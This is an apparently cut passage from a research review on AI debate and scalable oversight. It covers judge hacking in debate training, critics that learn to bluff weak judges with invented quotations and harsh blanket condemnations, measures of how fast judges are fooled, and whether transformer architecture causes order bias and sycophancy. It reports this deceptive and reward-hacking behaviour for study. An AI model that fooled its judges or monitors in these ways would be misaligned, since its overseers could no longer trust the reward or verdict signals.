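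Slower learning may explain some of the difference in timing. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly would also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. However, when the researchers matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run. A collapse could have begun in the remaining training, which was more than half of the run, but accuracy held.

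The tricks that fool a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. The difference in reward between training problems and new problems was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) presents a similar pattern as an advantage. In most of its tests, debate strategies optimised for persuasion lost no more performance on new questions than strategies optimised for truth, and often lost less. But a small loss is an advantage only if skill at the task carries over to new questions, and in the run without a critic, a way of fooling the judge also carried over.

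### What the critics learned

The critic in this experiment received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues prompted it either to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, or to present the strongest case against the proposer. After training, it behaved the same way with either prompt. The critic often conceded early on but rarely later. In its better critiques, it pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In others, it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

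In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. At 150 words, the critic wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking. But some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

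The team also tested a weaker judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, but the judge was easy to bluff. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In the QuALITY experiments, a program would have flagged invented quotations. This judge could have checked the claims against the full solution, but often accepted them anyway.

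When the proposer could answer the critique, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals helped even though they were poorly argued, with the proposer using capital letters and accusations of its own. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, probably because that judge was already performing well.

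A further experiment suggests that a judge can be too hard to persuade as well as too easy. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. Since it could recognise many of the errors, the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to keep its first opinion.

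### How a worse judge can train a better proposer

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team that ran a similar experiment at about the same time. That team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in a competition mathematics dataset. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic responded once to the solution in the shorter debates, while in the longer ones the proposer could then reply before the critic spoke again.

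The proposer's accuracy rose in both kinds of debate. It ended higher than when the judge read only the proposer's side and lower than with rewards based on the correct answers. But in the longer debates, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same drift appeared more slowly when a copy of the Qwen model judged, and debate did not clearly improve the solutions there. All these results come from one random seed, so another run might look different.

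The team partly blames the rule that gave the critic the last word. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main Kenton debates, where the judge stayed reliable much longer. The Qwen critic could write much more, up to 768 tokens per turn, and its main judge was a small model. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning, which made the task artificially harder.

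Training depends on how solutions compare with each other, which is how the solutions improved while the judge got worse. The Qwen team generated eight debates for each problem and subtracted the average reward from each result. Solutions that scored above the average became more likely, and those below it less likely. If a harsh critic lowers every solution's vote count by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, and the comparison stays the same.

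Suppose six of the eight solutions to a problem are right, and consider two imaginary judges.

| Judge | Approves right solutions | Approves wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Average reward | Lead of right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Lenient | 98% | 92% | 75.5% | 96.5% | 6 points |

The harsh judge is wrong more often than it is right, but it favors right solutions over wrong ones by a much larger margin than the lenient judge does. The lenient judge is far more accurate only because it approves nearly everything and most of the solutions are right. With only a few votes, random variation could easily erase its small margin. A developer who chose between these judges by accuracy would pick the one that is worse for training.

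It also matters who benefits from the judge's mistakes. A proposer without a critic gains whenever the judge approves a wrong solution, so it learns to cause that mistake. When a critic talks the judge into rejecting a right solution, the critic gains, but the proposer has no reason to encourage that mistake. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that approving a wrong solution teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward it deserved.

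In another Kenton experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers told the critic to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge became less reliable than it was with an ordinary critic. The proposer's accuracy still improved by about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The proposer was also told to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore this instruction because correct solutions earned more reward.

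Unfounded criticism is harmless to the proposer only if it affects right and wrong solutions equally. If long or unusual proofs are easier to discredit, the proposer will learn to avoid them even when they are correct. If the judge ends up rejecting everything, all the rewards are equal and the proposer learns nothing. The judge's accuracy also matters to anyone who plans to use its verdicts after training, such as to decide which solutions to trust.

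Rewarding the critic for bluffing has another drawback when one network plays both roles, as in the Kenton experiment, because it also trains the model that people would later ask for solutions. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive in other situations.

### Whether the critic needs to improve

In a debate, the critic is supposed to improve as the proposer does. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, tested whether this is necessary, using best-of-N sampling in place of training. They generated real replies and selected arguments on both sides, whereas Khan and colleagues had selected arguments against a placeholder opponent.

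For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right based on each exchange. The researchers could then strengthen the critic by choosing the critiques that lowered this probability the most, and strengthen the proposer by choosing the solutions whose probability stayed highest after critique.

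Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B a 70% chance. After seeing the most damaging critiques of each, the judge lowers A to 30% and B to 60%. A proposer that faces only the judge would submit A, while one that expects strong criticism would submit B. Debate helps if the solutions that hold up under criticism are more often correct.

The team used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. Sonnet got most of them wrong more often than right. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting by a weak judge's score does not always lower accuracy. Adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions. Adding a rebuttal improved them further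 on the programming questions and puzzles but made them worse on the Lean proofs.

These gains did not come only from extra computation. When the researchers let the proposer think for as long as a full debate would take, it did worse on the programming questions and puzzles than it did with debate, but better on the proofs.

Strengthening the critic made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, but it helped on five of the ten programming questions, where stronger critics were better at finding an input that made the program fail. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary ones. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming questions when the proposer could reply. Extra critiques may therefore help largely by reducing noise in the verdict.

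One published example shows how a critique can win without being correct. The problem is to find the average number of moves an object needs to visit every point when it moves at random between neighbouring points. With three points in a row and a start in the middle, the answer is 5, one move to reach either end and an average of four more to reach the other. The proposer's formula gives 6. The weaker critique also gave 6, so it found no error in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique gave 4 and rejected the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong, but so is the critique's figure of 4, which the judge accepted because it could not detect the error. On another question, the strongest critic would win just as easily with a false calculation against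 a correct solution.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about critics that do not learn. In their preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two findings may apply to different stages. Best-of-N only picks from what the model already writes for one question, so it cannot discover a trick that works on every question, whereas a proposer in long training has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a better critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. With 28 questions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

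### How deeply and how quickly models fool a judge

The weakened judge in the Kenton experiment was easier to hack, but it was both a worse judge and further behind the proposer, so either could explain the result. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. The skill-gap model of Engels and colleagues suggests that the difference in ability between the judge and the model it judges should matter. Alternatively, the judge's own ability could decide the outcome, whichever model it faces.

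Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first. There was no critic, so the experiment tested fixed judges rather than debate. Wang ran twelve pairings of model and judge two to four times each.

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training starts, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the model had used up:

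fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The fooled fraction is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and F is the share it accepts later. One judge went from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, a fooled fraction of about 0.81. The fraction is 0 if the judge's acceptance rate never changes and 1 if the judge comes to accept every wrong answer.

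Wang also measured each judge's discrimination before training, as the probability that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with better discrimination were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size did not predict this well across families. With the smaller Qwen model, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers reached fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

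The results on how quickly judges were fooled went against the skill-gap explanation. If a judge's lead over the model protects the judge, one with a larger lead should take longer to fool. To test this, Wang chose two comparisons in advance and counted the training steps until the fooled fraction reached one half.

| Model and judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Steps until half fooled |
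|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, 3B judge | 6.3 times | 26 |
| 1.5B model, 7B judge | 4.9 times | 90 |
| 0.5B model, 1.5B judge | 3.1 times | 19 |
| 1.5B model, 3B judge | 2.0 times | 37 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner. The better judge took longer to fail even though it faced a stronger model. The size of the difference depends on the threshold, because the 7B judge levelled off just below one half and some of its runs never crossed it. At a threshold of 0.3, the difference in the first comparison shrinks from a factor of about 3.5 to 2.6, but its direction is the same.

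Two comparisons cannot settle the question. Across all 12 pairings, speed had no statistically reliable correlation with either the judge's discrimination or the skill gap. Wang could not formally separate the two explanations for either speed or depth. The pairings also share models and judges, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent pairings would.

Training helped little, raising the model's average accuracy on new problems by no more than 4 points in any pairing. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained about 5 points, so the judge was probably limiting its improvement. The smaller model made no reliable gain even with the correct answers, so its failure to improve under a judge may have had nothing to do with the judge.

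The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model they oversee. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model. In the other, a 0.6B judge faced the 1.5B model, but the judge could solve about as many of the problems because it came from a newer generation. By the end, the model fooled that judge almost completely, but it did the same to a 1.5B judge.

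## Whether the results depend on the transformer architecture

Wang's judges came from different developers, but all were transformers, like nearly every other AI judge and debater in recent experiments. If the transformer architecture makes models easy to persuade, the results so far might not hold for debates with other kinds of judge.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that the way transformers process text may lead them to favour early arguments, or to repeat whatever is in front of them, regardless of their training. The other is that a judge fails because it checks claims badly or has learned to please people, in which case a network of any design with the same strengths and weaknesses would fail in the same way.

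An experimenter could test whether the architecture matters by replacing a transformer judge with a network of another design that knows as much and checks claims equally well. If the results depend on the architecture, the judge's accuracy should change, and habits such as favouring the first speaker should disappear or take another form. The results should stay about the same if they depend instead on what the judge knows and how well it checks claims. The experimenter has to measure that knowledge and ability with tasks other than debate, because two judges matched on how they respond to debaters would judge alike by definition.

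Both explanations can be partly right. A new architecture might make a network worse at finding a quotation in a long transcript. The network would then judge badly because of its profile, which the architecture would have caused.

### Debates without transformers

Debate has already worked without transformers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters and judges were people. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a convolutional network, a design that detects local patterns in images. The debaters were untrained search programs that explored 10,000 possible continuations before revealing each pixel.

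| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar could change its claim, it won if the judge picked any wrong digit. When it had to name a digit first, it played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and won if it succeeded in any of them. Debate helped under both rules, but with four pixels, requiring the liar to name a digit first added 25.5 points, more than twice the gain from debate without that requirement. Changing the rules therefore made a large difference even though the judge and debaters stayed the same.

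Move order also affected the experiment's results. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. The judge saw which pixels the players had revealed but not when, so it could not have preferred early or late moves. The second player gained from being able to respond to the first, as the second speaker may in debates where language models take turns.

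*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the QuALITY experiments because it used text rather than pixels. Each program picked a sentence from a passage to support an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge answered a multiple-choice question after reading that sentence instead of the passage.

Three of their five judge models were not transformers. Two used TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The third used fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears. The other two judges were versions of BERT, an early transformer. For each judge, a program searched for the sentence that would most convince it, and the researchers then showed the same sentences to people. The table gives results for 100 four-choice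 questions from English exams.

| Who or what chose the sentence | People picked the supported answer when it was right | People picked the supported answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Program targeting the answer-only TF-IDF judge | 71.4% | 26.9% |
| Program targeting the fastText judge | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Program targeting the smaller BERT judge | 68.4% | 28.4% |
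| Program targeting the larger BERT judge | 71.0% | 29.9% |
| People | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Every method helped right answers more than wrong ones. The fastText program raised right answers by 22 points and wrong answers by 9, while the program for the smaller BERT judge raised them by 16 and 13. The word-matching programs were worse at finding support for wrong answers. Similarly, GPT-4 lied poorly in the Michael study, which helped the judges.

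The researchers also had competing programs for all four answers contribute sentences, and asked people to answer from those sentences alone. The transformers had no consistent advantage in this test. People were right 73.2% of the time with sentences from the fastText program and 69.9% to 72.4% with sentences from the two BERT searches. On a second set of questions, about dialogues, people did best with the smaller BERT model's sentences (83.8%), but slightly worse with the larger model's (75.0%) than with fastText's (77.3%).

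These results show that convincing a judge can produce useful evidence even when the judge is not a transformer. They do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the judges also differed greatly in ability. Given the full passage, the word-matching judges answered 30% to 33% of the exam questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while the BERT judges answered 65% to 69% correctly.

### How much transformers differ from one another

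Transformers differ in how they judge debates, so the architecture alone does not determine the outcome. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. Wang's similar-sized judges from different developers were fooled to very different degrees.

Order preferences vary even more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favored one position, choosing it about 69% of the time.

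The preference for the first answer can also change while the networks stay the same. The 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, favoured the first answer on average, but their preference was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. It was three times as strong when they judged an answer's relevance as when they judged how natural it sounded.

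Letting a model reason before it answers also seems to reduce order bias, without reliably removing it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, while models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, are almost immune. *Reliability without Validity* found a weaker effect. Its researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all stay within 5 points of an even split, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

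### What training contributes

Training can make a model agreeable, whatever its architecture. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used the labels to predict which answer people preferred.

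Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people preferred an answer, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for predicted approval, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of preference data, people often showed no preference for the more validating answer, and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

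If preference data were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become sycophantic when developers train them on it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by following three open models through training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that people or other models preferred. In one test, a user described their background and beliefs and asked which of two positions the model supported. The table shows how often the model took the user's side.

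| Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Each model's agreement rate rose by about 20 points, although its architecture stayed the same. Another test measured how often models gave up correct answers after a user objected, and SmolLM3's rate fell from 65.9% to 42.6%. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases. Preference data may reward agreement, as Sharma and colleagues found, but these models had already learned most of their tendency to agree before preference training.

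The first column shows that all three models took the user's side more than 70% of the time before any training as assistants. They may have learned this from ordinary text, where a passage that begins with someone's opinions usually goes on to express similar ones. But all three are transformers, so their agreement with the user at this stage could also come partly from the architecture.

A transformer's persuasiveness can also change a great deal without a change of architecture. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that further training and prompting did more than model size to make chatbots persuasive on political issues, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The chatbots had no opponent, so the result bears more on consultancy than on debate.

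### How attention can favour early text

The best evidence for the architectural explanation concerns order bias. In each layer of a transformer, the attention mechanism combines information from other words into a weighted average for each word. Most language models also have a causal mask, which limits this information to the word itself and the words before it.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when many such layers follow one another. Suppose each word in a three-word text divides its attention equally among itself and the words before it. After one layer, the third word draws a third of its content from each of the three words, and the second word draws half of its content from the first. In the next layer, the first word therefore reaches the third both directly and through the second. Its share of the third word's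 content rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. The paper proves that this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the words mean.

Position encodings, which tell the network where each word is, can partly offset this. One kind lowers a word's attention score by an amount m for each step of distance. With t layers, the words with the most influence are then roughly this far back:

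distance = t / (e^m − 1)

If m is 1, the distance is about 6 words with 10 layers and 12 words with 20 layers. A larger penalty favours recent words, and more layers favour earlier ones.

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight and report its label. The networks did better when the matching item came early in the list, and adding layers strengthened this bias. The architecture caused the bias in this case, because the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists.

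The training data also mattered. In these experiments, networks with position encodings learned to do well at both ends of the list and badly in the middle only when the matching item was always first or last during training. Large language models often show the same pattern with long texts.

The theory also leaves out residual connections, which carry each word's content forward from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them and compares its predictions with the measured influence of words in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Its predictions were about 85% closer to the measurements than those of the simpler theory. The predicted influence was often greatest at the beginning and end of the text.

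A debater whose words have more influence on a network's calculations does not necessarily win the argument. GPT-4 nearly always chose the last team in competition debates, Gemma-3-4B usually chose the first debater in the Carro experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference in the same experiment. If all three use causal masks, as most language models do, the mask cannot by itself determine which debater a judge favours. It may create a tendency that training can strengthen, cancel or reverse.

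Architecture can also rule out an order bias. *Maya a1* (2026) points out that a network treating the options as an unordered set cannot favour one because of its position. This would suit a judge choosing between two separate answers, but it would be harder to use in a debate, where the judge has to know which speech replies to which.

### Soft attention and sycophancy

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, also blamed the transformer's structure for sycophancy. Attention in transformers is "soft", meaning it spreads some weight over much of the text, including irrelevant parts. They argue that this makes a model likely to repeat whatever appears in its context, for example by agreeing with a user's opinion.

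In another of their examples, which involves no opinion, they gave three models two sentences about Saratoga, a city in California with many parks, and then asked where the mayor of San Jose was born. All three answered Saratoga, and they answered Sunnyvale when the sentences were about Sunnyvale instead. Training a model to please people would not readily explain this mistake, so some apparent sycophancy may be a more general kind of distraction.

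Weston and Sukhbaatar then tested a remedy on 200 trivia prompts. LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered 82.0% correctly when the prompts contained no opinion, but only 62.8% when the user suggested or rejected an answer. The researchers had the same model rewrite each prompt to remove the opinion and then answer the new version. Its accuracy rose to 80.3%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss.

The model still had soft attention, so soft attention did not make the errors unavoidable. But the result also fits the researchers' theory, because the opinion was no longer in the model's input when it answered. To test whether soft attention caused the errors, they would have needed a similar network without it. They also acknowledge that training to predict the next word encourages repetition, since a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again. A network of another design would learn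 the same tendency from the same text.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) later located sycophancy more precisely, finding its clearest signal in a small number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. These heads gave more weight to a user's disagreement just before the model changed its answer, and adjusting them reduced the number of changes. This helps explain how a transformer gives in to a user, but it does not show that only a transformer would, because in a transformer any information that passes from the user's words to the reply has to go through attention. A network without attention would have to carry that information some other way, and could learn the same habit.

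### Networks of other designs

State-space models are the main alternative to attention. They process a text in order and keep a running summary of it, instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this design removes order effects by comparing four transformers with three state-space or related models, including two from the Mamba family.

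In the first test, the same word appeared several times among random words, and the prompt ended with that word again. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the words that had followed it earlier. They averaged the results over 5,000 random prompts, so the meaning of the words could not explain any preference. All seven models tended to repeat the words that had followed earlier occurrences, and the strength of this tendency depended on where those occurrences were in the prompt. Mistral, a transformer, favoured later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba favoured earlier ones, but the two types of architecture did not differ consistently across the seven models.

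In a second test, the models had to recall one of five short sequences hidden in a long text. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable than the others, particularly when the sequence was near the end. This may reflect their architecture, but the models also had different training, and the Mamba model had only 130 million parameters while most of the transformers had 7 billion or more. The experiment shows that order effects are not unique to transformers, but not how much architecture contributes to them.

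Diffusion language models start with missing words and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Many are still transformers, but without the causal mask. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared this method with ordinary left-to-right prediction using the same architecture and data for both, so a diffusion model does not need a new architecture.

Removing left-to-right prediction changes a model's weaknesses. Ordinary language models that learn "A is B" often fail when asked about B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why this problem is much milder in diffusion models. But *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that diffusion models have a position bias of their own, relying too heavily on nearby text.

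State-space models, such as Mamba, have different weaknesses. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) reviews studies in which Mamba did worse than transformers at understanding long texts, copying from them and learning from examples in a prompt. A judge with these weaknesses might not notice that a debater had changed a quotation between the first and third rounds. The weaknesses may not last, since *Mamba-3* (2026), a newer design, outperformed popular alternatives on several language tasks after the same training.

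Researchers do not appear to have compared sycophancy or debate judging across these architectures yet. The wide variation among transformers shows that architecture alone does not determine a judge's accuracy, but testing more transformers would not show whether a different architecture would raise or lower the whole range. For example, if transformer judges ranged from 55% to 85% accuracy depending on their training, state-space judges might cover the same range, or they might range from 40% to 70%.

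### Mistakes that models share

Even among transformers, the debate experiments may cover a narrower range of models than they appear to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judge preferred the related model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers was the largest.

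Perez and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this in 2019. Each of their programs was most convincing to the judge it targeted, and similar judges tended to find the same sentences convincing. In debate experiments where the judge and debaters belong to one model family, both debaters may share a misconception with the judge, so the honest one may fail to challenge it. A result from such an experiment might not hold for another family, even if both families are transformers.

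Agreement between model families is weaker evidence than it seems if they make the same mistakes. Those mistakes might come from the transformer architecture, or from training, since developers train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Comparing more transformers would not separate these causes.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would train networks of different designs on the same data, such as an ordinary transformer, a transformer that reads in both directions and a state-space model. Comparing the first two would test the effect of left-to-right processing, and the third would show what happens without attention. The Mamba-3 researchers have already done the first stage of such training, using the same 100 billion tokens of text and the same procedure for their model and the ones they compared it with. These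 models read up to about 2,000 tokens at a time, enough for a judge to read a short debate but not for a debater to read a QuALITY story.

The researchers would then train one copy of each network to agree with users and another to find errors, using the same examples for every architecture. Afterwards, they would give each copy arguments from advisers who defend wrong answers. The figures below are invented to show what different results would mean.

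| Judge | Accepts a wrong adviser after training to agree | Accepts a wrong adviser after training to find errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 70% | 40% |
| State-space model, if only training matters | 70% | 40% |
| State-space model, if architecture has a separate effect | 55% | 25% |
| State-space model, if it learns less sycophancy from the same examples | 50% | 40% |

The last row describes a case where architecture affects how readily a network learns to be sycophantic, which neither simple explanation covers. Comparing finished commercial models would probably not reveal this effect, because they differ in training as well as architecture.

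If the state-space model learns more slowly than the transformer from the same amount of data, it may judge worse simply because it knows less. The researchers should therefore make two comparisons. The first would use networks trained on the same amount of data, and would measure the total effect of changing the architecture. The second would use an earlier version of whichever network learned faster, chosen so that both networks were equally good at general knowledge, finding quotations and spotting errors. If a difference between the judges disappeared in the second comparison, those abilities would probably explain it. If the difference remained, that would be better evidence for a direct effect of architecture, though some other ability could still explain it.

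The experiment should also have debaters of all three designs argue the same questions, with every judge reading every debate in both speaker orders. The nine resulting pairings would let the researchers tell a weak judge from one that favours debaters like itself. For each pairing, they would record how many right and wrong answers the judge changed, its preference for the first or second speaker, and its accuracy after one-sided advice.

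If two judges are each right about 70% of the time, detecting a 5-point difference in their accuracy would take roughly 1,300 debates per judge, assuming each judge read different debates. Fewer would usually be enough if the judges all read the same debates. But even with thousands of debates, researchers could not attribute a difference to architecture if they had trained only one network of each type, because two networks with the same architecture can turn out differently by chance. They would need to train several of each type from different random starting points and check that the differences between architectures were larger than the differences within each one.

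Finally, researchers should train debaters against each judge while keeping the judge fixed. Two judges may do equally well with ordinary arguments but have different weaknesses that only a trained debater would find. If debaters of every design learned the same tricks against judges with the same training, the weakness would probably come from the judges' training. If the tricks depended on the judge's architecture, even among judges of matched ability, results from transformers would be a poor guide to how other judges fail against trained debaters.
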